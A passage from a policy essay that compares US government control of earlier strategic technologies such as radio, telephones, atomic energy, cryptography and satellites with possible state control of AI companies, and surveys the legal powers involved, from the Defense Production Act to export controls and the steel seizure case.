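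Their claim is also partly true by definition, because their measures include government control of an entire board and the merger of key AI teams into a federal agency. A government that had taken either measure would already have most of what an owner has, so it would have little need to own the shares. The claim is more informative if it covers only the milder measures, but the evidence for that narrower claim is still thin.

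This kind of control may also lead the state to press harder than is good for the country. In the example, pressure makes the state 5 better off and the owners 7.5 worse off, a combined loss of 2.5. A state that collects only a quarter of the surplus bears only a quarter of the commercial damage it does. As the owner it would bear all of that damage, which is an argument for public ownership.

The Pentagon's Emil Michael wants the government to control AI companies without owning them. When asked on *Squawk on the Street* on 16 September 2026 whether the government should take stakes in AI companies, he answered "I hope not". According to BOL News, his reason was that these companies had become some of the largest businesses in the world and the government should not "get in the middle". A month later, he told The Information that the government could use export controls and other executive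 powers against companies that would not cooperate (*Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). According to Stan, he said that Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw a model whose safeguards someone had bypassed.

Michael's objection to state stakes is hard to treat as the administration's policy. Trump had said in June that his team would look into giving the public a stake in AI companies. The government already held 10% of Intel and a golden share (a small holding with special rights such as a veto) in U.S. Steel. The Pentagon was taking stakes in other companies, and Michael was deploying up to $200 billion in federally backed loans to businesses that included AI companies, according to Jewish World Review. In March, Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic’s Rival* (2026) reported, from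 financial disclosures, that he had a multimillion-dollar stake in a competitor of Anthropic. The stake is a reason to be cautious about his judgement of Anthropic, though it does not show why he opposes public ownership.

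## What happened to earlier strategic technologies?

In the twentieth century, the United States repeatedly had to decide who should own and direct a strategic technology. Five cases cover most of the range of outcomes: radio, the telephone and telegraph lines, atomic energy, cryptography (the making and breaking of codes) and communication satellites. In each case, some officials or legislators wanted more public or military control than they got. The government kept long-term ownership only of atomic weapons and the plants that make them.

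### Radio

Private companies built most of American radio. By 1912 the only important company running stations was American Marconi, a subsidiary of a British company that the Navy distrusted. The Navy also worried about interference, because stations that transmit on similar frequencies drown each other out. According to CIMSEC, a website on maritime security, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels argued in 1916 that the only solution was for the Navy to operate every coastal radio station. He asked Congress to buy out the commercial stations within two years.

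A 1912 law allowed the president to close or take over radio stations in wartime, and Woodrow Wilson used it on the day the United States went to war with Germany in April 1917. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) describes how the Navy added more than fifty commercial stations to its own network, closed the rest and made amateurs take down their antennas. Rival companies held patents on different parts of the best radio equipment, so none of them could lawfully build it. The Navy broke this deadlock by promising to protect manufacturers from patent claims.

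Daniels wanted to make the Navy's radio monopoly permanent. The Navy had bought most of the commercial coastal stations during the war, and at hearings in December 1918 a congressman accused Daniels of buying them without the consent of Congress. The committee unanimously shelved Daniels's bill the following month, according to *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* (Howeth, 1963), a chapter of a naval captain's history. The Republicans, who favoured private industry, had just won both houses of Congress. Commercial operation resumed on 1 March 1920, nearly three years after the Navy took over.

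By then the Navy had found another way to end British control. British Marconi had offered General Electric over $3 million for 24 of its alternators, the best long-distance transmitters of the time, and wanted exclusive use of them. *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963) describes how two naval officers met General Electric's directors in April 1919 and talked them out of the sale by appealing to their patriotism. One of the officers told the company that President Wilson took an interest in the matter. Wilson's part remains uncertain because nobody examined it until 1929, when he and the officer were both dead.

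General Electric now needed another customer. It bought out the British shareholders of American Marconi and in October 1919 founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over the business. Only Americans could be directors, and foreigners could vote at most 20% of the shares. The Navy had brought about this change of ownership without buying any shares, and a naval officer attended 29 of 32 board meetings to present the government's views. The Navy's negotiators had also offered to ask Congress to give the new company a monopoly, but Daniels hesitated to approve the agreement, so General Electric went ahead without it. RCA dominated long-distance radio anyway, because it had the right to use the key patents.

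### Telephone and telegraph lines

American telephone companies were also private, which was unusual. In Britain the Post Office took over the telegraphs in 1870 and bought the last large private telephone network in 1912, according to Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office*. Albert Burleson, who ran the American Post Office, had argued since 1913 that it should do the same, but he made little progress until the First World War.

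In the summer of 1918, telegraph operators threatened to strike. Burleson told Congress that the government needed control of the lines to keep military communications running and to stop spies from using them. Wilson promised to use the power only if the telegraph workers struck, and Congress granted it for the duration of the war. Although the union had already called off its strike, Wilson signed the resolution on 16 July and ordered the takeover six days later.

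The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network, so the managers of AT&T, the dominant company, stayed in charge. By January 1919 a board made up entirely of industry executives was operating the system. The government guaranteed AT&T's dividend of $8 a share and bore the risk of losses. Burleson, who thought competition wasteful, told rival companies to plan mergers and approved 34 of them. He seems to have wanted a single national network for reasons of his own, although the arrangement looks like capture by the industry.

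Many supporters of public ownership had expected lower prices, since the Post Office didn't need to make a profit. Prices went up instead:

- From August 1918, new subscribers paid $5 to $15 for installation. The charge fell to $3.50 after the armistice in November.
- Long-distance rates rose by 20% in January 1919, although calls cost half as much late in the evening and a quarter as much after midnight.
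- Burleson approved higher local rates in March 1919.

The rate increases came to about $50 million, and the government still lost about $13 million. State control probably did not cause most of the need for higher rates. An AT&T vice president told Congress that the company's payroll had risen from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919, and that the price of copper had doubled between 1914 and 1917. Private owners would have wanted higher rates too, but they would have had to persuade regulators in dozens of states. Burleson could overrule those regulators, and the Supreme Court upheld his right to do so. State control therefore made the increases quicker and easier, and perhaps somewhat larger.

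By the summer of 1919 the Post Office had lost nearly all its allies. Customers resented the prices, and state regulators resented losing their powers. The unions had found the government no easier to bargain with than the companies, particularly after Burleson declared a strike against it impermissible. Even the congressman who had sponsored the takeover said he owed Congress an apology if it meant higher rates. The government returned the lines to their owners at midnight on 31 July 1919, exactly a year after taking them. AT&T had higher rates and fewer competitors than before the takeover.

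### Atomic energy

There was almost no private atomic energy industry for the American government to take over. German chemists split the uranium atom at the end of 1938, and physicists who had fled Europe warned the government that Germany might build a bomb. The government paid for small studies at first. In 1942 the army took charge of what became the Manhattan Project, which had cost about $2 billion by the end of the war and employed well over 100,000 people at its peak. Companies did much of the work as contractors. DuPont, for example, built and ran the reactors that made plutonium, and the government paid its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

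After the Second World War, Congress had to decide who would control the country's atomic plants and knowledge. The War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have let serving officers run the new atomic energy agency and imposed severe penalties for breaches of secrecy. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against the bill. Senator Brien McMahon proposed a civilian commission instead, and President Truman supported him. The armed forces won a liaison committee that could advise the commission and take complaints to higher authority, but no seat on the commission.

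The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave five civilian commissioners control of the entire American atomic programme from the start of 1947. The government owned all the material that could sustain a chain reaction and nearly all the plants that produced it. Nobody could patent an atomic weapon, and information about weapons was secret as soon as anyone thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government.

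The scientists had won the argument for civilian control, but the programme's purpose remained largely military. For years the commission's main business was producing bombs for the armed forces, and during the 1950s presidents moved more and more finished weapons into military custody.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on reactors by letting companies own them under a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. Officials hoped that atomic power would become a large civilian industry, and feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would sell reactors to the world first. The government kept ownership of the fuel until Congress changed the law in 1964. Private owners also wanted protection from the cost of an accident. Insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, so in 1957 Congress added $500 million of public cover and capped the owners' liability at the combined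 $560 million.

As a lasting result, private and public utilities generate nuclear electricity under licence, while the government owns the weapons, the laboratories that design them and the main factories that make them. Contractors still run most of those laboratories and factories.

### Cryptography

The state had a head start in cryptography as well, but lost it. The National Security Agency (NSA), founded in 1952, employed many of the country's best cryptographers and published almost nothing. Outside researchers began to catch up in the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over a tapped line. British intelligence had discovered much the same ideas a few years earlier, but keeping them secret until 1997 did not stop academics from finding them too.

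The US government first tried to control the ideas behind cryptography. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society that publishing cryptography research might break arms export law. The next year the government put secrecy orders on two inventions, one by a university professor and one by a small private group in Seattle. The inventors protested publicly, and the government withdrew both orders within months.

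Export rules worked better for a time, because companies that sold software abroad had to obey them. The government treated strong encryption as a weapon and generally let companies export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and the 128-bit keys that American customers could buy have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In 1995 a researcher in France found a 40-bit key in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 computers. A foreign intelligence agency could presumably have done it faster, so the rule protected the NSA's access at the expense of American companies' customers.

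Free software was harder to control. Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case without charging him.

The NSA designed the Clipper chip, announced in 1993, as a compromise. It would have given telephone users strong encryption, but two government agencies would each have kept half of every chip's key for investigators with legal authority. Officials hoped the government's own purchases would make the chip the standard, but private buyers didn't have to use it, and few people bought it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption and get around the part that let investigators in.

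By the late 1990s, companies needed strong encryption for online shopping and banking, and foreign firms were selling it. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list of weapons to the Commerce Department's rules. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most retail encryption products, with keys of any length, after a single review. After more than twenty years of trying, it had failed to control who could use strong encryption. It still decides which codes may protect its own secrets, and it had other ways to read people's messages, through secret access to telegrams and internet data.

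### Communication satellites

Public and private money both went into the first communication satellites. The armed forces and NASA, the civilian space agency, paid for several experiments. AT&T designed and paid for Telstar, which relayed live television across the Atlantic in July 1962. No company had its own rocket, so NASA launched Telstar at AT&T's expense.

AT&T could have built an international satellite network. This worried people who thought it would extend the company's telephone monopoly into space, as well as people who wanted to beat the Soviet Union to a global system. A group of senators wanted public ownership, arguing that taxpayers had paid for the rockets and much of the research. They filibustered until the Senate voted to end debate, for the first time since 1927.

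The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to run the American part of an international system. The act reserved half the shares for telephone and telegraph companies and offered the other half to the public. Each group elected six directors, and the president appointed three with the Senate's consent. COMSAT raised $200 million in 1964, and AT&T became its largest shareholder with 29%.

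The government kept control in several other ways. NASA provided the launches, the Federal Communications Commission regulated COMSAT's prices, and the State Department guided the company's dealings with foreign governments. The Pentagon discussed sharing COMSAT's satellites but decided to build its own. COMSAT kept special privileges for decades, until Congress removed the last of them in 2000 and the arms company Lockheed Martin bought it.

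### What separates the cases?

| Technology | Who developed it | What triggered state action | Who took control | How long | Owner afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Private companies, with the Navy as a large customer | War, interference and fear of British control | The Navy | April 1917 to March 1920 | RCA and other companies |
| Telephone and telegraph lines | Private companies | War and a threatened strike | The Post Office, through the existing managers | August 1918 to July 1919 | The same companies |
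| Atomic energy | The government, through contractors | War and fear of a German bomb | The army, then a civilian commission | Reactors until 1954; weapons permanently | The government for weapons; utilities for power stations |
| Cryptography | The NSA in secret; universities and companies in public | Loss of the NSA's lead | The NSA, and the State and Commerce Departments | Late 1970s to 2000, with looser rules since | Anyone |
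| Communication satellites | NASA, the armed forces and companies | Soviet competition and fear of an AT&T monopoly | A regulated private company with three public directors | 1962 to 2000 | Private companies |

War explains the two seizures of private property better than anything else. Daniels and Burleson had both asked for control in peacetime and failed to get it. The war brought legal authority and a Congress willing to defer to the president, but neither lasted long after the armistice. But war doesn't explain why the government kept its monopoly on atomic weapons, since that also began in wartime.

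State funding from the start partly explains why the government kept some technologies and not others. It already owned the atomic plants in 1946, so it could keep them without paying anyone, but it would have had to buy the telephone system. *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, written while the country was still paying for the First World War, valued AT&T's network, the Bell System, at about $1.2 billion and named the cost of buying it as the main obstacle in the public's mind. Ownership alone wasn't enough, however, since Congress refused to give the Navy a radio monopoly even after it had bought most of the coastal stations.

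A civilian market seems to matter more. Atomic energy allows an unusually good comparison, because the government paid for both reactors and bombs and kept both secret. It let companies into the reactor business, which had prospective civilian customers, but not into the bomb business, which had none. This could also be because bombs are more dangerous than reactors in private hands. Satellites fit the same pattern, since the commercial service went to a private company and the Pentagon built its own.

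Control of cryptography failed partly because knowledge spreads easily, but that doesn't fully explain it. Engineers all over the world knew how to build a telephone exchange in 1918, and the Post Office could still seize the exchanges because they were physical. The other technologies also depended on things a state could find, such as wires, radio stations, uranium plants or rockets, whereas encryption needed only an ordinary computer and a program that anyone could copy. A state's power over a technology therefore seems to depend less on who understands it than on whether using it requires equipment the state can find.

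Congress also ended military control of a technology after each world war. It refused to leave radio under the Navy in 1919 and took atomic energy away from the Army in 1946, both times over the objections of the service involved. Its reasons differed, and the second decision still left the government with a monopoly. But both decisions count against the idea that military control, once established, can only grow.

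Five cases are too few to determine how much each of at least five possible causes contributed. The atomic bomb had state funding, wartime urgency, no civilian market and exceptional destructive power, and any of these could have been decisive.

### Is there a general rule?

Grogan (2026) claims in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that every dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) that materially changes the power of states has come under government authority "in national security applications", and he expects the same of AI. His examples are nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography, though he cites no sources for their histories.

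If those quoted words mean only that a government decides how its own forces and agencies use a technology, the claim is almost true by definition. A government that lets companies sell encryption to everyone, for example, still chooses the codes for its own messages. No case could count against the claim, so it can't be used to predict who will control an AI company.

They may mean instead that the government can keep a strategic technology away from its enemies. In that case, cryptography refutes the rule, because the NSA had good reason to want foreign governments and criminals to use weak codes but could not prevent them from using strong ones. Grogan himself says encryption spread beyond the reach of regulation. He also says the government subjected it to "mandatory key escrow demands", but the Clipper chip was voluntary for private users.

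For AI, the most important question is whether a government can make an unwilling supplier serve it on the government's terms. The five cases hardly test this. AT&T cooperated with the Post Office, and General Electric gave up the Marconi sale when naval officers asked. When one telegraph and cable company resisted an order to merge its operations with a rival's, Burleson removed its managers, which supports Grogan. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is more recent evidence against him. Months after designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon was still not using its model for the work Anthropic had refused, and was buying from other suppliers. Grogan would presumably reply that excluding a supplier is also an exercise of authority. But if obedience and exclusion both confirm his rule, it is hard to imagine what would contradict it.

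Elon Musk has said that in 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage from Starlink, his satellite network, to Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack Russian ships. A state can therefore depend, even in wartime, on a strategic technology that a private owner controls. But Ukraine had no authority over an American company, so the case doesn't show that the American government would have accepted such a refusal.

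The choice of examples also favours the rule. Historians remember radio, the atomic bomb and the Clipper chip partly because the government fought over them. The transistor gets less attention in this debate, although missiles, radar and computers all came to depend on it. Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, invented it in 1947 and within a few years was licensing it to other companies, including foreign ones. The armed forces paid for research and bought many of the early transistors, but they didn't take over the industry. A list that included the transistor, the jet engine and the microprocessor would make government purchasing, rather than takeover, look like the normal outcome.

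The government also seized ordinary industries. It took over the railways in the First World War and many factories and mines in the Second, often because of strikes, and President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 until the Supreme Court stopped him. An industry evidently did not have to involve strategic technology to be seized. The threatened telegraph strike may have contributed as much to the 1918 takeover as any special quality of the telephone.

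All five cases are also American. Janson and Yoo note that virtually every other country put its telephones under a government department, usually the post office, and Britain did so in peacetime. A sample of telephone systems from twenty countries would suggest that lasting state ownership is normal. The American cases are therefore a poor basis for a general rule about states, though they are a better guide to companies under American law.

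People on both sides of the argument about nationalising AI pick examples from this history. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites public laboratories' achievements in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, says that government control of communications produced protected monopolies and stagnation. The wartime telephone mergers support R Street's point about monopoly. The Manhattan Project shows that a government can develop a new technology very quickly when it pays for it, but we can't tell from either example how often state control succeeds.

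A fairer test would list the technologies that armed forces considered important at the time, without regard to who ended up owning them, and then count the outcomes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) still lists how the private sector typically develops national security technology as an open research question.

### Which case does AI resemble?

AI differs most from atomic energy in who paid for it. Private investors paid for the leading models and most of the data centres, although public agencies and universities funded much of the early research, as Grogan stresses. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $35 billion in today's money, and the four largest technology companies planned about twenty times that in capital spending for 2026. Congress could give the atomic plants to a commission in 1946 without taking them from anyone, but an equivalent law for AI would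 take property from millions of shareholders. AI companies also earn most of their money from civilian customers, whereas atomic weapons had none.

The comparison with atomic energy works better for equipment. A government could track uranium because making bombs required large plants and scarce material, and training a leading AI model similarly requires many thousands of advanced chips. But chips also have many harmless uses, so a government that owned all of them would run much of the economy's computing.

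The telephone takeover is a closer financial match to AI, because private owners in both industries had to keep investing. AT&T installed 168,000 telephones in the first three months of 1919, at an average of about $150 of capital each. Janson and Yoo conclude from the takeover that government operation works best when a technology is stable and needs little new investment. AI is changing quickly and needs heavy investment, though one year of wartime inflation is slim evidence for so broad a conclusion. AI companies would also be harder for a government to afford. The Bell System's property was worth less than 2% of a year's national output in 1918, while Anthropic alone was worth nearly 5% at its offer price in 2026.

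If a war led to a takeover, the telephone case suggests officials would leave the existing managers in place, because nobody else could run the companies. The managers might then have considerable influence over the government's decisions, as AT&T's did.

Radio is the best precedent for what the government has done with AI so far. The Navy worried about a foreign rival and stopped the sale of the most advanced equipment by pressing a company's directors. The argument over selling Nvidia's chips to China has similar causes. However, the Navy could help create a single national company because one firm owned the crucial transmitter and the British owners of another agreed to sell their shares. They sold reluctantly, partly because they thought Congress might legislate against foreign control. The United States has several competing AI companies, and none needs the government to find it a market.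 Radio interference also gave the Navy a technical argument for a single operator, and AI has no equivalent problem.

AI resembles cryptography once a model's weights are public, because a government can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Before release, a leading model is easier to control than encryption software, since one programmer could write an encryption program at home but could not train such a model there. A government can therefore hope to control the most capable models for as long as few companies can build them, but must expect to lose control of older ones. Grogan points out that freely available weights also help governments, because no supplier can withdraw a model that the state runs itself. The spread of AI would then make it harder for a government to deny the technology to others, but would not weaken its own use of it.

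COMSAT shows how a legislature can give the public influence over a private company. Congress did this before the company had shareholders, while the government controlled the only rockets that could launch its satellites. AI companies already have owners, and some have arrangements that protect the founders' control. To get seats on their boards, the government would need to offer something the companies can't easily get elsewhere, such as electricity or permission to export.

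Returning an AI company to its owners would also be less complete than returning the telephone lines. The Post Office kept no lines when it gave them back in 1919, but a government that ran an AI company for a year could return the shares, offices and data centres and still keep a copy of the model weights.

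## What can the US government lawfully make an AI company do?

In 1918 Congress passed a resolution that let Woodrow Wilson take over the telephone lines. It has passed nothing similar for AI, so a president who wants to direct an AI company has to rely on laws about arms factories, exports, patents and telegraph lines. Some of these laws are very broad, but most are better suited to stopping a company from doing something than to making it work for the state.

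### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. The act allows the president to issue priority orders, allocate resources and gather information.

A priority order, or "rated order", requires a supplier to serve the government before its other customers. The president can issue one when he thinks it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". This power is broad because the federal purchasing rules, in *Subpart 11.6*, define national defence to include energy production, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. In October 2026 the Trump administration even turned to Defense Production Act funds to raise petrol and diesel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). Guidance from FEMA, the federal emergency agency, tells businesses to accept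 a rated order if they normally sell the product or service and can meet the delivery terms. For an AI company this would mean serving the government first, with the same model that everyone else gets. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks up to a year in prison, a serious penalty for executives, as well as a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for such a company.

*Priority in contracts and orders*, the official text on govinfo, excludes employment contracts, so the president can't use the act to stop researchers from resigning.

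The allocation power goes further, letting the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. He could perhaps use it to reserve part of a cloud provider's computing for the armed forces. The government used the power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has barely used it since, according to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. A proposed rewrite of the act, submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026), would also limit such control to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days.

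To administer the act, the government can also demand reports, issue subpoenas and inspect a company's records and premises. President Biden relied on this power for his 2023 order on reporting, which President Trump later revoked.

All three powers are temporary. The 2014 and 2019 renewals lasted five and six years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. The stopgap law that Trump signed in early September 2026 extended the powers by only about ten weeks. Its draft text, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December.

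### Can an order change the product or its terms?

The Department of War threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026, but did not issue an order, so no court had to decide how far the act reaches. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes two demands the government might have made. One was for the same model without Anthropic's terms of use, and the other was for Anthropic to retrain the model so that it no longer refused certain tasks.

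On the first demand, the government would argue that a model with the same weights is the same product, and that only the contract changes. Anthropic would argue that its restrictions are part of the service, so a version without them is a product it doesn't sell to anyone. The regulations seem to help the company on either view. By default, a supplier may reject a rated order for "an item not supplied" or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. But the Commerce Department can override both defaults, and the dispute would then depend on what the act itself allows.

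James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the military appeals court, supports a narrow reading. He notes that federal agencies have claimed they can make a company accept contracts for products it doesn't ordinarily make, but he thinks Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to grant that power. Courts have also grown sceptical of agencies that find vast powers in vague statutes. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the act applies to AI, thinks neither side is certain to win. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government on terms of use.

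Forced retraining looks much more like a demand for a new product. The government could reply that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, but that case relied on an older and vaguer law, so the government would have a firmer basis here. A company might also object to retraining on free speech grounds, claiming that its choices about how a model behaves are editorial. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, called the threat to make Anthropic redesign its safeguards probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history.

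If judges accept Rozenshtein's distinction, companies have a reason to build their limits into the model itself, because the government would find those limits harder to remove by order than limits that exist only in a contract.

The threat of an order may work even if the order would fail in court. Because refusal is a crime, Bullock expects a company to obey under protest and immediately ask a judge to halt the order temporarily. Many companies would settle before going to court.

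### Shutting a supplier out

A supply-chain-risk designation doesn't order a company to do anything. Two statutes provide for it:

- Under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, the Department of War can exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems. The department must find in writing that this is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and it must notify Congress.
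- Under a 2018 law on federal supply chains, other agencies can exclude a supplier too. They normally have to give it notice and 30 days to respond, and it can challenge the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington.

Under the older statute, the risk is that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Congress evidently had foreign spies in mind, and a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms doesn't fit that definition well. This is one of the points at issue in Anthropic's court challenge to its designation. Rozenshtein adds that a government can't easily call a product a security risk and also claim to need it so badly that the supplier must hand it over.

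### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends a sensitive item abroad. The department can put a class of items on a public list, or tell a single company that it needs a licence. An "export" also includes releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States. Criminal violations carry up to 20 years in prison. The act exempts most of the department's decisions from the ordinary rules of judicial review, but a company can still argue that the department exceeded its authority under the act or violated the Constitution.

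This law affects how easily AI wealth can move abroad. A company may need the government's permission to move unpublished weights to another country, and the government can refuse. The law generally does not restrict weights that a company has already published. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the largest closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May, before companies had to comply.

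The rules on chips are stricter. Since 19 November 2026, a company has needed a licence for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in countries including China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A data centre may also need a licence to start serving such a company with chips it already has. Much of the foreign computing capacity that an AI company would need if it left the United States therefore depends on chips under the same controls.

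Export law doesn't cover a purely domestic release, but a company may be unable to tell its foreign users from its American ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required licences only for foreign access, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. In effect, the export rule let the government block domestic release too.

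It is less clear whether the department had that authority. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties asked about the legal basis, and that the department withdrew the controls at the end of the month while reserving the right to reconsider. A person who types a question into a model receives an answer, not the weights, and it isn't obvious that the company has exported anything except the answer. The House has passed a bill that would let the department license remote access to controlled chips. This suggests that some legislators doubt current law covers remote use, although Congress sometimes writes a bill only to clarify existing law.

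### Secrecy orders and communications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies when someone seeks a patent. If a defence agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. An order lasts a year, and the office can renew it. An inventor who breaks it can go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation for losses that an order causes. Roughly 6,000 such orders were in force in the early 2020s.

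An AI company can mostly avoid this power by not applying for patents. Companies tend to protect weights and training methods as trade secrets, so officials often have no application to read. The act also doesn't give the government a copy of the working model.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 descends from the laws that Wilson used. During a war or threat of war, the president can close wire communication facilities or place them under government control. He can do the same to radio stations in other national emergencies. The government must compensate the owners, and an owner who rejects its offer receives 75% of it immediately and can sue for more.

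A president could use section 706 to cut a data centre's connection to the internet. He probably could not use it to run the AI company that uses the data centre, because the law covers transmitting messages, and an AI company mainly produces text that others transmit. The government would presumably argue that the company's servers are part of the transmission service.

### Paying for what the government takes

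The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, normally the market price, for property it takes. The amendment limits the government's power rather than granting it, so officials need another law that authorises the taking. If they have one, the owner usually can't stop them and can only sue for the money afterwards.

The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, and model weights are probably trade secrets. But a court would struggle to price a copy. Compensation depends on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, and a company whose weights the government copied would still have the originals. If officials kept the copy secure and used it only for their own work, the loss might be little more than the licence fees the company would have charged. If the copy leaked,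 the loss could be most of the company's value.

The government seldom has to pay when a rule only makes property less valuable. It would have to pay full value if it took Anthropic's shares, but would probably owe nothing if it delayed the company's next model. Officials therefore have a financial reason to control a company without buying it, which may explain more of the American pattern of control without ownership than respect for private property does.

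### The steel seizure case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The company presidents stayed on as managers for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which did nothing, and the companies sued.

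The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Black wrote that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found no basis for the seizure in either. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes. The Court also held that being commander-in-chief did not entitle Truman to take private property at home to keep production going.

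Two statutes allowed some seizures, but Truman had not followed either. A provision of the Defense Production Act let the government requisition property, but government lawyers called that process too slow for the crisis. Congress let the provision lapse in 1953. A provision of the Selective Service Act is still law. It lets the president order goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces and take possession of the plant if the owner refuses.

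Lower courts and later justices have relied more on Justice Jackson's concurring opinion than on Black's. Jackson sorted presidential acts by whether Congress had approved them, opposed them or done neither. The table applies his categories to a hypothetical order for a company to give the Department of War a copy of its model weights.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | An order for weights that might fall here |
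|---|---|---|
| Authorised the act, expressly or by implication | At its greatest | One under the Defense Production Act, if the act covers things a company doesn't sell |
| Neither authorised nor forbidden it | Uncertain, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" | One under the president's own powers, in an emergency that Congress has not addressed |
| Opposed it, expressly or by implication | At its "lowest ebb" | One that relies on a power Congress has refused or withdrawn |

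Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. The company would argue that the weights order belongs there too, because Congress once allowed requisition and then let the power lapse. That lapse is weaker evidence of congressional opposition than the 1947 decision, since Congress may let a law expire only because a war is ending. The government would argue for the first category, on the grounds that a copy of the weights is a product it can order. Its case would be stronger against a company that already installs its model on customers' machines than against one that has never shared its weights.

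Without a statute, such an order would probably fail in peacetime, given that Truman lost in court during the Korean War. Under the Defense Production Act, the outcome is much harder to predict. Bullock's advice to obey first and sue immediately would be risky here, because officials could keep a copy of the weights even if they lost the case. The company would need a court to block the order before it handed anything over.

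Congress can also expand what a president may lawfully do by not objecting. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a president's settlement of claims against Iran partly because Congress had long tolerated similar settlements. If Congress tolerates years of improvised orders to AI companies, a later president may be able to cite that inaction as permission.

### Which rungs need a new law?

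| Rung | Existing powers | What would need an act of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Information gathering under the Defense Production Act; inspection of patent applications | A permanent duty to report |
| Testing before release | Voluntary agreements | Compulsory testing |
| Priority contracts | Priority orders and allocation; the threat of a supply-chain-risk designation | A clear power to change the product or, probably, its terms |
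| Veto over release | Export controls; secrecy orders on inventions in patent applications; communications powers, mainly in war | A power to stop a purely domestic release |
| Shareholding | Purchase by agreement; conditions on a foreign takeover | A forced transfer of shares |
| Full ownership | Temporary possession of plants under the Selective Service Act, with compensation | Permanent ownership of the company |

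The government got its golden share in U.S. Steel because the president could have blocked the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel, and the share was one of his conditions for approving it. He would not have this power over an AI company that no foreigner was trying to buy.

Members of Congress have drafted bills to address several of these gaps. One, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to remain able to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026). A House draft from June would require audits of the largest developers twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

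According to The Cairo Review, a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The same words appear in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Their bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The programme would develop options for Congress, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise, but the bill itself would not nationalise anything. More immediately, developers would have to give the department their code, training data and model weights on request. That would move an order for weights into Jackson's first category, at least for testing.

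## What has the US government done to AI companies since 2025?

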